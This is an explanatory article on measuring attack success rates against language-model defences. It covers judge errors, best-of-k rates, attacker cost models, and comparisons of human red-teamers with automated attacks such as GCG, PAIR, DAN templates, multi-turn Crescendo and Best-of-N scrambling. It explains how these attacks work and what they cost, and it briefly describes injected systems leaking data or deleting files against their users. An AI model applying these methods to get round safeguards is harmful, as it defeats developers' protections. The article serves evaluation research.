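# Attacker effort in testing AI defences: hand-tuned attacks on single prompts and automated attacks on thousands

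## What attackers spend and what a success rate counts

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon or for a convincing phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer built it to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, but in a prompt injection it is someone else, who hides instructions in material the AI system reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, to make the system act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a system sending private data to a stranger, deleting files or sending emails the user never authorised.

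Developers defend against both with extra training, filters on inputs and outputs, and standing instructions to the model. None of these comes with a proof that it works, so people test them by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. Red-teaming used to produce mostly descriptions of how to get past the defences. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it increasingly produces a number, the attack success rate, which people use to rank models, defences and attacks.

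An attack success rate depends on how much effort the testers put into each request and on what they count. One tester gives an expert an afternoon with each of a handful of requests, and another runs a script over thousands. The same defence can show a success rate near 100% in one test and near 0% in the other, even when both testers are honest.

### From a base prompt to a percentage

A test starts from a list of base prompts, which are the undisguised harmful requests or goals an attack tries to get fulfilled. JailbreakBench, a public test set, has 100 of them in ten categories. The attacker disguises a base prompt and sends it to the target. An attempt is one attacking input and the response to it. A judge, either a person or a program, then decides whether the response counts as a success.

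Judging whether an attack succeeded is hard. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the experts 88% of the time. Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier, missed 47% of the real jailbreaks but raised false alarms on only 7% of the rest. A simple rule-based judge missed 16% and raised false alarms on 23%.

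Errors of that size move the result a long way. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge with the same overall accuracy on two equally vulnerable systems can still make one look safer. Take the error rates above and suppose an attack truly works half the time. Llama Guard would report 30% and the rule-based judge about 54%. Against a perfect defence, the rule-based judge would still report 23%. There is a nastier case too, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out: a defence that contains a filter much like the judge can score almost perfectly, since it blocks exactly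 the responses the judge would have flagged.

As Chouldechova and colleagues note, "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that succeeded, and papers differ on how many tries the attacker had at each goal. Suppose a tester makes k attempts on each of n base prompts, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j on prompt i succeeds and 0 if it fails.

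| Measure | What it counts | With k attempts on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt success | Whether, or with what probability, an attacker succeeds on one particular base prompt within a stated budget | maxⱼ sᵢⱼ for that prompt i (or the chance that it equals 1) |
| Aggregate attack success rate | The share of a set of base prompts on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget | the same as the best-of-k rate |
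| Best-of-k rate | The share of base prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds; with k = 1 it is the one-shot rate | (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ |
| Attempt-level rate | The share of all attempts that succeed, whichever base prompts they were aimed at | (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ |

In these definitions, the budget is the hours, attempts, computing or money the attacker may use. An aggregate rate means very little without its budget. Allowing more attempts can raise the best-of-k rate but cannot lower it, while the attempt-level rate may not change.

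### Who does the work, and what the work is tuned to

Discussions of attacker effort tend to conflate who does the work with what the attack is tuned to. A person writes and revises a hand-tuned attack for a particular prompt or target, while a program produces and revises an automated attack, with no human work on each prompt. Both people and programs can tune an attack to a single base prompt or to all the base prompts at once.

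*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example of hand-tuning single prompts. The paper's automated attack had failed on some requests to GPT-3.5. One author reworded each of those requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The reworded prompts kept the machine-generated part of the attack, so their success wasn't due to the manual work alone.

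People also write attacks meant for every prompt. Since late 2022, internet users have shared jailbreak templates, blocks of text that anyone can attach a question to. The text often tells the model to play a character who has no rules. *Do Anything Now* (2023), named after the best-known template, collected 1,405 templates from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. Some took real work, such as the 36 that one Discord account refined and shared over 250 days, but reusing a template takes almost no effort. The researchers ran 55 of them against 390 questions, five times each, for a total of 107,250 attempts. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 68.5% of attempts succeeded, and the best template succeeded 99.8% of the time.

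Those figures somewhat overstate the templates' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a template, including 97% of the ones about political lobbying. Questions about illegal activity are the better test, because GPT-3.5 rarely answered them without a template. Adding one raised the rate from 5% to 52%.

On the November 2023 version, the same templates succeeded 10.3% of the time, and the best of them 47.7%. The new version would not answer "what is the result of 1 + 1" inside many of the old templates, so *Do Anything Now* suggests there may be an undisclosed safeguard against them. When the researchers put random typos into a tenth of the words, the best result rose back to 85.7%. The 55 templates had become a static attack set, a list of known attacks that stays the same whatever the defence. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises to suit how a particular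 defence works or responds. Adding typos was a very crude revision, but it undid much of the apparent progress.

For a program tuned to one prompt, the standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the method Zou and colleagues introduced. It is a gradient search. The program leaves the harmful request alone and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. It then looks for the suffix that minimises

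L = −log p(an agreeing opening | request + suffix)

on the theory that a model which starts by agreeing will usually carry on. At each step the program uses the model's gradients (the direction in which small changes would lower L) to shortlist promising replacements at each position. It draws 512 candidates, each with one token changed, computes L exactly for all of them, and keeps the best. Then it repeats, 500 times. This requires access to the model's internals, though a finished suffix sometimes works on other models too. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes tuned to one request each broke 56 of 100 requests.

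The same program can tune a single suffix to many prompts at once by minimising the sum of the losses for 25 requests. On Llama-2, the resulting suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests, a higher success rate than that of suffixes tuned to individual requests. On Vicuna, a weaker target, both methods succeeded close to 100% of the time. A suffix like this comes close to a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain with little or no further tuning. An attacker can also find a widely effective suffix without aiming for one. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a GCG suffix tuned to one request on one model can also work on others. Testers therefore need to measure what an attack works on separately from the effort spent tuning it.

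Some automated attacks use gradient search, and others use a second language model to write the attacks. In PAIR, a method from Chao and colleagues, an attacker model writes a disguised request, a judge scores the target's response, and the attacker model uses the failed attempt to try again. PAIR runs 30 conversations of up to three rounds each, so it makes at most 90 attempts per base prompt. Repeated sampling is a simpler method that sends the same input many times and keeps any response that succeeds. This can work because models generate words partly at random. A variant called Best-of-N makes a small random change to the prompt each time. Nasr and colleagues also use reinforcement learning, which updates the attacker model's weights according to how well its attacks score, and a genetic search in which a model suggests mutations to candidate prompts.

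### What it costs to attack n prompts

An automated attack can still take a lot of computation. GCG runs 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so it needs 256,000 evaluations of the target model to produce one 20-token suffix for one base prompt. Chao and colleagues put the running time at 1.8 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The success rate may not reflect this computation. If the tester takes the final suffix and draws one response, the result is a one-shot rate (k = 1), which doesn't count the evaluations used to find the suffix.

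PAIR found a jailbreak for Vicuna in 34 seconds for 2.6 cents, but figures quoted per success can mislead when successes are rare. On Llama-2, PAIR broke only 4 of 100 base prompts, with a reported average of 56 queries per success. That average leaves out the 96 failures, each of which used the full 90 queries. Including them brings the total to 8,864 queries, or 2,216 per success.

A simple formula keeps these costs apart:

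C(n) = F + cn

The total effort of attacking n base prompts is C(n) = F + cn. F is the one-time effort of writing a template or building and tuning a program, and c is the additional effort each prompt requires. The average effort per prompt is F/n + c, which approaches c as n grows, even when F is large.

In this formula, GCG's effort can be mostly per request or mostly up front. Tuning a separate suffix for each request takes almost no upfront work beyond setting up the software, and c is 256,000 evaluations. Tuning one suffix on 25 requests at once takes up to 25 times as many evaluations at each step, or 6.4 million in all, but each further request then takes a single attempt. The two approaches need about the same number of evaluations for 25 prompts. For 1,000 prompts, separate tuning needs 256 million evaluations, while the shared suffix still needs about 6.4 million.

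Cormac Herley (2010), a researcher at Microsoft, had made the same distinction for internet crime in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Herley asked why so few of the internet's then two billion users came to harm when so many neglected basic security, and explained it by the attackers' costs. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, so C(2N) < 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so doubling the targets doubles the cost, and C(2N) = 2C(N). One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer broke even, the same $2,800 would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage effort on each of 386 people.

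With scalable attacks, "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley told the workshop where the paper appeared, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. One study Herley cites found that personalised phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%. That 4.5-fold better yield would not make up for reaching a hundred-thousandth as many people. To make up the difference, a targeted attacker needs victims worth far more than average and a way to identify them.

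Doubling the number of prompts multiplies the cost by (F + 2cn)/(F + cn), which is close to 1 when the fixed cost dominates and close to 2 when the cost per prompt does. Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* sets the stronger condition that C(2N) be far below 2C(N). By that standard, the hand-written template is scalable, but GCG run afresh on every request is not, even though it is automated. PAIR also fails this test because its cost grows in proportion to n, but at a few cents a prompt on a weak target, few attackers would care. In practice, the useful comparison is between c and the value of a success.

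Herley's criminals want money and don't care whose it is. Some people who attack language models are similarly indifferent. A spammer who wants a thousand abusive messages can use whichever ones the model will write. Somebody who wants the answer to one dangerous question is closer to what Herley calls the traditional threat model, in which a single attacker keeps trying against a single target until something works. Herley argues that this threat model can't describe the whole internet, since that would take two billion attackers, but it can still describe the attacker a developer worries about most.

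### An invented example

The following figures are made up and assume a judge that never errs. An expert who charges $100 an hour spends three hours on each of five base prompts and breaks all five, for a total of $1,500, or $300 a prompt. A program attacking the same defence makes 50 attempts on each of 1,000 base prompts, at one cent an attempt, for a total of $500. It breaks 200 of the prompts, and 400 of its 50,000 attempts succeed.

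The expert's aggregate attack success rate is 100%. The program's is 20%, which is also its best-of-50 rate, and its attempt-level rate is 0.8%. All three percentages are correct, so a developer who wanted to look good could publish 0.8% while a rival published 100%. The program is far cheaper, at $2.50 per broken prompt. At the same pace, the expert would take 3,000 hours to work through all 1,000 prompts, at a cost of $300,000.

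The expert's 100% success rate deserves some suspicion because it rests on only five prompts. Someone who could break only 55% of such prompts would still break all five about one time in twenty. The rate also leaves out failed attempts. If the expert needed 40 messages per prompt to get one through, only 2.5% of the expert's attempts succeeded, which is fairly close to the program's rate.

The 0.8% is also sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of the 49,600 failed attempts as successes, it would add 496 false successes to the 400 real ones. The judges that Chao and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates between 4% and 23%, though about half the responses in that test set were real jailbreaks, and flat refusals should be easier to score. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to catch such errors, which adds work for each success that reported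 attack costs rarely include.

A customer may need an answer to one particular request that is among the 800 the program failed to break. This customer can't buy that answer for $2.50, because that figure is an average that spreads the cost of the failures over the 200 prompts that did break. The program has spent 50 cents on the customer's own prompt without breaking it. Another thousand attempts might or might not succeed, depending on that prompt's own odds, which 50 failures don't settle. Paying an expert $300 for three hours' work starts to look reasonable, provided the record on those five prompts carries over to this one.

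## Two comparisons of human and automated attacks that disagree

Paying an expert to work on a prompt that a program failed to break makes sense only if people can break prompts that programs can't. Two large studies bear on this, but their headline results conflict. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, found in 2024 that people far outperformed automated attacks, but researchers at Dreadnode, a security company, found in 2025 that automated attacks outperformed manual ones.

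### Scale AI's red-teamers and six programs

The Scale AI study took its base prompts from *HarmBench*, a benchmark designed for automated attacks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), who introduced it, argued that manual red-teaming scales poorly and that papers on automated attacks used at least nine different test set-ups, which made their results impossible to compare. One neglected setting, the maximum length of the target's reply, could change the success rate by up to 30%.

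HarmBench keeps such settings constant and supplies 510 base prompts covering seven kinds of harm, including cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment. A hundred of the prompts include background material, such as a profile of the person a misleading email should persuade. These are closer to what a real attacker would need a model for. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of them and found none, compared with half for an older test set.

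An attack succeeds on HarmBench if the model carries out the request or clearly tries to. Malicious code with a bug in it still counts, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure whether models refuse, not how competent they are. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one method, though none of the methods worked well on all the models. The methods included jailbreaks that people had written earlier, but nobody attacked the models by hand during the study.

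By mid-2024, several new defences had brought the success rate of automated attacks close to 0% on benchmarks like this one. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) considered those tests too narrow because the attacks had to succeed in a single turn (one message and one reply), whereas chatbot users can keep talking. Few automated attacks could continue over several turns at the time, so the Scale AI team used human attackers.

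Most of these red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release, and at least six of them worked on each defence. They attacked 240 HarmBench prompts through a chat window, with no access to the model's internals. Each person had up to 30 minutes per prompt. If the first person rated the result only partly successful, a second tried the prompt without seeing the earlier work. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried the same way. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, no second person tried a prompt on which the first had failed outright.

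All four defences were modified versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. RR and CYGNET interfere with the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model against attacks on that internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful reply. The six automated attacks were GCG, PAIR and four others, all run at HarmBench's default settings. Li and colleagues also calculated a combined rate, which counts a prompt as broken if any of the six attacks broke it.

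| Defence | People | Any of the six programs | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figures) | 0% (developers' figures) |

The study's best-known claim is that people succeed more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks break less than 10% of the time. This fits LAT, at least when each automated attack is counted separately. It doesn't fit RR, where people succeeded only 51.7% of the time, or DERTA, where the automated attacks together broke over two-thirds of the prompts. The 0% automated figure for CYGNET comes from its developers' paper. They may have used a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing that figure directly with the human one.

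However, people did beat the automated attacks on every defence, and the judging can't explain this because its rules were, if anything, stricter for people. A reviewer had to approve each human jailbreak, and then GPT-4o had to agree, which removed between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o picked out likely successes and one person confirmed them.

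The automated results were also a poor predictor of how well the defences would resist human attackers. RR and LAT resisted automated attacks almost equally well, but people broke LAT far more often than RR.

### Skill, turns and extra people

Li and colleagues say that their results are not a one-to-one comparison and do not prove that human red-teaming is superior. The human red-teamers had several advantages unrelated to being human.

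The most obvious difference is that the human attackers could hold a conversation, while all six automated attacks had to succeed in one turn. Of the human successes on HarmBench, 91.6% took more than one turn. The 537 jailbreaks that Li and colleagues published contain 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each. The researchers left out Crescendo, an automated attack that leads up to the harmful request over several messages, because its code was not yet available.

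Automated attacks also succeed more often with more turns. The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues later ran Crescendo on 159 HarmBench prompts against ordinary Llama-3-8B, the model underneath Scale AI's four defences, and it succeeded on 61%. The defended versions are harder targets, so this doesn't show that Crescendo would have matched the human attackers, but it suggests that the single-digit rates underestimate what automation could do.

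The people may not have needed all those turns. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed the successful Scale AI conversations into single messages and tried them on four other models. The condensed versions succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, in some cases more often than the original conversations. But they still benefited from what a person had learned from the model's replies about what to ask. Several turns may therefore help an attacker find a jailbreak more than they help deliver it. Delivery also matters, though. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) wrote jailbreaks with the same content in single-turn and multi-turn form and found that the two forms succeeded at different rates.

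The extra people probably explain less of the gap, since a second or third person joined only under certain conditions. The published rates cover the whole procedure, so they don't show how the first person would have done alone. The combined automated rate had a similar advantage, because each prompt had six chances. On DERTA, the combined rate was nearly double that of the best single program.

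Another advantage was that the people could adapt. In a survey after the test, several described learning how each defence behaved. RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, so they worked out which words to avoid. One red-teamer found that a trick they had relied on against CYGNET almost never worked on LAT, and came up with another. The programs could not change their approach to suit a defence in the same way, although GCG and PAIR do revise their prompts for each target.

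Because of this learning, the 30-minute limit also understates the effort behind each success. What somebody worked out on the tenth prompt was still useful on the two-hundredth, so some of the work was done once and reused on many prompts. Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, but a newcomer with a single prompt to break might need much longer.

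Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions within 30 minutes each. The researchers dropped the limit and stopped the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their rate against any of the HarmBench defences. The researchers suspect that attackers need expertise in the subject. Hours of red-teaming are therefore not a consistent measure of effort, even when the same group does the work.

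The study showed that these four defences were much weaker than they appeared in automated tests. It is still unknown how much of the gap came from human skill. Li and colleagues suggest a future experiment that restricts people to one turn. Giving automated attacks several turns against the same defended models would be just as useful.

### What Crucible counted

Dreadnode's website, Crucible, hosts puzzles in which users try to get a language model to break its rules. In many of them, the model holds a secret string, called a flag, that it is instructed not to reveal. In others, users try to make the model produce a particular phrase or misuse a connected database. Users can type into a chat window or connect a program, and Dreadnode provides sample code. The website checks solutions with signed tokens, so success is much less uncertain than in tests that require judging whether a reply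 is harmful.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity up to March 2025, during which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. They reported that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only 5.2% used automation. The main unit behind these percentages is the user–challenge pair, which covers all of one user's attempts on one challenge.

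| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 69.5% | Share solved among the 347 user–challenge pairs with any automation |
| 47.6% | Share solved among the pairs with no automation |
| 48.8% | Share solved among all pairs |
| 5.2% | Share of pairs with any automation |
| 1.97% | Share of individual attempts that succeeded |

The paper's 5.2% figure matches 347 of 6,627 user-challenge pairs, a total found by adding up the number of users on each challenge. The abstract gives the figure as a share of users, and a later passage gives it as a share of attacks, but neither description fits.

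The attempt-level rate is so much lower because users could fail as often as they liked. In one automated session, a program failed 613 times before getting the protected data, which counts as one solved pair but gives an attempt-level rate of 0.16%. A few heavy users also strongly affect the 1.97% rate. The most active made 37,698 attempts, over a sixth of the total.

The researchers had to infer who was using automation. They divided each user's activity on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual. They then used a classifier to find less obvious cases, based mainly on the number of requests, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. Finally, two language models reviewed the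 suspicious sessions, and a session was labelled automated if either model classified it that way. Mulla and colleagues expect that this mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

These rules define automation partly by persistence. Someone who typed three messages and gave up went into the manual group, and so did a program that succeeded on its fifth request. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't cover all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated one is closer to 70. Even that is about nine times as many attempts per session, so the groups in the Crucible comparison differed in number of attempts as well as in method.

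The automated attacks on Crucible also differed from those Scale AI tested. Over half of the 347 automated pairs were hybrids, in which the user had both manual and automated sessions on the same challenge. Mulla and colleagues counted these as automated, even though the solution could have come from a manual session. Hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time and purely automated efforts 76.9%. Each challenge is also a single goal, so anyone who writes a program for it has put human work into that particular goal, whereas Scale AI's programs ran without human work on each goal.

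### Who chose to automate

At Scale AI, the researchers decided who would attack each prompt and how. Crucible's users made those choices themselves, so the users who automated their attacks may have differed from the rest from the start. Automating an attack requires programming skill and enough interest in the challenge to make the effort. Many of the other users were probably casual visitors. The median user made 18 attempts in all, and 41% of users never solved a challenge.

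An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose automation makes no difference, and strong users solve 70% of the challenges they try while everyone else solves 45%. Only strong users automate, but they also account for one in ten of the manual pairs. The success rates would then be 70% for automated work and 47.5% for manual work, almost exactly what Crucible found.

This explanation is unproven, and some selection effects make automation look worse. A user who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so the easiest successes are counted as manual. Users who turn to automation after failing by hand use it on their hardest cases, which might be why hybrid approaches did worse than pure automation.

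The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. Reweighting the paper's manual success rates for each challenge to match the automated group's mix gives an overall rate of about 48%, almost the same as before. That leaves skill, persistence and automation itself, whose effects we can't separate with these data. Comparing the same users' results with and without automation would help, although they would still have chosen when to use it.

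Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual attacks were 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but selection makes this result hard to interpret too. The comparison includes only successes, and quick successes are the least likely to involve automation, so it doesn't show that a person would solve the same challenge faster than a program. The medians they give, 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones, also imply a ratio of 7.7 rather than 5.2, and they give a median manual time for a challenge that, according to their own table, nobody solved manually.

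Dreadnode has a commercial interest in automation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents the company's own AI agent for red-teaming, and Pearce and Landers also worked on the Crucible study. This interest doesn't make the study's data wrong, and the researchers themselves discuss several of the selection problems. The study also dates from an earlier period, when users mostly had to build their own automation. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes more recent research in which autonomous agents solved most challenges of this type.

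Low use of automation extended beyond Crucible's hobbyists. Eleven of 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they made different comparisons. Scale AI compared experienced people with ready-made programs that had one turn each. The Crucible study compared people who used automation, often alongside manual work, with a mostly casual crowd. Experts can beat off-the-shelf programs even if determined users with custom programs beat casual visitors.

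The two comparisons also counted success differently. Scale AI counted each prompt once for the whole group of people, while Crucible counted each challenge once for every user who tried it. Crucible's 22-point gap almost disappears under Scale AI's method, because users collectively solved 28 of the 30 challenges by manual work alone and 29 with automation. This comparison is uneven too, since the manual group had about 18 times as many user-challenge pairs. But it shows that the 22-point gap measures how often individual users succeeded and gives little information about which challenges each method could solve.

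Zhang and colleagues show that test conditions can greatly change the results even when every attacker is a program. They ran five multi-turn attacks on HarmBench, first with each attack's usual settings and judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges with no restarts, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an attack called Foot-In-The-Door fell from 93.1% to 22.6%, moving it from first place to fourth. Crescendo's rate fell less, from 61.0% to 45.9%, and it rose from fourth place to first.

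A fair comparison of people and programs would give both sides the same prompts, the same version of the target, the same number of turns, the same knowledge of the defence and the same judge. Researchers should assign attackers to methods, preferably at random, count success in the same way for both, and report the resources each side used. Giving both sides the same number of attempts wouldn't equalise their effort because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, each attempt takes a person much more work than it takes a program. They also warn that the average entrant in an open competition is a poor substitute for a skilled attacker.

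Some recent tests come closer to this. Nasr and colleagues compared people and programs on the same 29 scenarios. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, scores both kinds of attack on the same 45 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Seven specialists spent 144 hours on the human attacks, which cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, at about $52 per successful strategy. They attacked only 42 of the 45 combinations, and the paper counts the other three as human failures, so their highest possible success rate was 93%.

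## Repeated sampling and the difference between one prompt's odds and an average

In Scale AI's study, people succeeded on about half of the prompts against the defence RR, far more than the six automated attacks combined. A few months later, a much cruder program did about as well, succeeding against RR on 52% of 159 HarmBench prompts. It randomly scrambles the spelling of a request, sends it, and repeats with a new scramble until the model complies or the program reaches 10,000 attempts. It can't plan, hold a conversation or learn from a refusal.

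This method is called Best-of-N jailbreaking. Its success rate depends so heavily on the number of attempts that researchers have tried to find the law relating the two, but they disagree on what it is.

### Ten thousand tries per request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program that randomly shuffled letters inside words, switched letters between upper and lower case, and replaced occasional characters, while keeping the request readable to a person. GPT-4o judged each response, and the program stopped work on a request at the first apparent success. People then reviewed every response GPT-4o had flagged and accepted any that contained information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete.

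With 10,000 attempts per request, the program succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Sonnet and never on Gemini. The program also succeeded on 67% of requests to CYGNET, another defence from Scale AI's study, after the researchers adjusted its system prompt. Similar attacks worked with pictures of text and recorded speech. These figures are for 2024 models, and their makers have released several generations since.

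Most successes took far fewer than 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Sonnet and half of those to GPT-4o, where it cost $9.

Scrambling a request matters as well as repeating it. With 500 attempts per request, scrambled requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on three leading models. But no particular scramble worked reliably. When Hughes and colleagues reused the exact text that had worked, it succeeded only 46% of the time on Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also found no pattern separating the scrambles that worked from those that didn't.

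*LIAR* (2024) points out that scrambled text is easy to detect. People can spot it at once, and so can a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. A service could also notice an account sending thousands of garbled versions of one question. The 2024 results therefore measure what happens when nobody stops the attacker from trying again.

### The odds on one prompt

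Suppose each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, the chance that all k attempts fail is close to e^(−pk), which depends only on the product of p and k. A prompt with p = 0.01 breaks within 100 attempts 63% of the time and within 300 attempts 95% of the time. If p is a hundred times smaller, the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

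This formula suits Best-of-N because the program draws each scramble independently and doesn't use the earlier replies. p is an average over all possible scrambles, some of which work far better than others. The formula suits PAIR less well because PAIR's later attempts build on its earlier ones. It wouldn't describe a person's attempts at all.

Anything that raises p proportionally reduces the number of attempts needed. Hughes and colleagues put a long series of examples of a model complying with harmful requests before each scrambled request. The examples alone broke only 6.3% of requests on Sonnet, but adding them to scrambling cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

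### The same average from very different prompts

A benchmark has many prompts, each with its own p. Averaging the formula over n prompts gives the best-of-k rate a tester should expect:

ASR(k) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

At k = 1 this is the average of the pᵢ, but for larger k the average alone no longer determines it. Suppose three invented sets of prompts each have an average p of 0.01. In set A, every prompt has p = 0.01. In set B, a tenth of the prompts have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0, so no number of attempts will break them. Set C is in between, with p spread evenly from 0 to 0.02.

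| Attempts per prompt | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 57% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 95% |

A one-shot test can't distinguish these sets. The attempt-level rate can't either, because it should be about 1% for all three however long the test runs, provided the tester makes all k attempts on every prompt. Yet a persistent attacker will eventually break every prompt in set A, while nine-tenths of those in set B will stay safe however many attempts the attacker makes.

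For a given one-shot rate, set A is also the worst case for a defender facing a persistent attacker. Because (1 − p)ᵏ curves upwards as a function of p, any spread in the odds raises the average chance that all k attempts fail. Putting the one-shot rate into the single-prompt formula therefore gives a ceiling on the best-of-k rate, and for a set like B that ceiling is far above the actual rate.

The difference matters even more to somebody who wants one particular answer. Suppose 50 attempts on a prompt have failed. If the prompt comes from set A, its odds haven't changed, and another 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it comes from set B, it almost certainly can't be broken. Only 0.5% of breakable prompts would survive 50 attempts, so the chance that this one is breakable has dropped from 10% to about 0.06%.

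Real prompts vary in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by how many attempts each needed, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Some requests are hard to get almost any model to answer. RR was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that it protects against different things.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

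Hughes and colleagues found a regular pattern in their averages. For most models,

−log ASR(k) ≈ a k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the type of input. This is a power law, and it makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Once most prompts have broken, −log ASR is close to the share still unbroken, so the formula roughly describes how that share shrinks.

The pattern is odd, because (1 − p)ᵏ shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the individual prompts in the Best-of-N data and found that each one did follow an exponential curve. The average didn't. (The "monkeys" come from an earlier paper on repeated attempts at maths and coding problems, where the same puzzle arises.)

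The simplest example has p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

After 9 attempts, 10% of prompts remain unbroken, and after 99 attempts, 1% do. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts. In set A, every additional 100 attempts cut the unbroken share to 37% of its previous value.

The averages behave differently because the easy prompts break first, so the remaining prompts are harder on average even though each prompt's odds stay the same. The first attempt on a random prompt from the even spread succeeds half the time. If 50 attempts on that prompt have failed, it is probably a hard one, and the next attempt has only a 1 in 52 chance of succeeding.

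Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt odds across prompts, which says how common each value of p is. In words, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density itself follows a power law with exponent b − 1 near zero. In symbols, for positive constants b and C,

f(p) ≈ C pᵇ⁻¹ as p → 0 ⟺ −log ASR(k) ≈ C Γ(b) k⁻ᵇ for large k

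where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The step from right to left needs some mild conditions, including that no share of the prompts has p exactly equal to zero. Set B violates this condition. Its failure rate levels off at 90%, so no power law can describe it.

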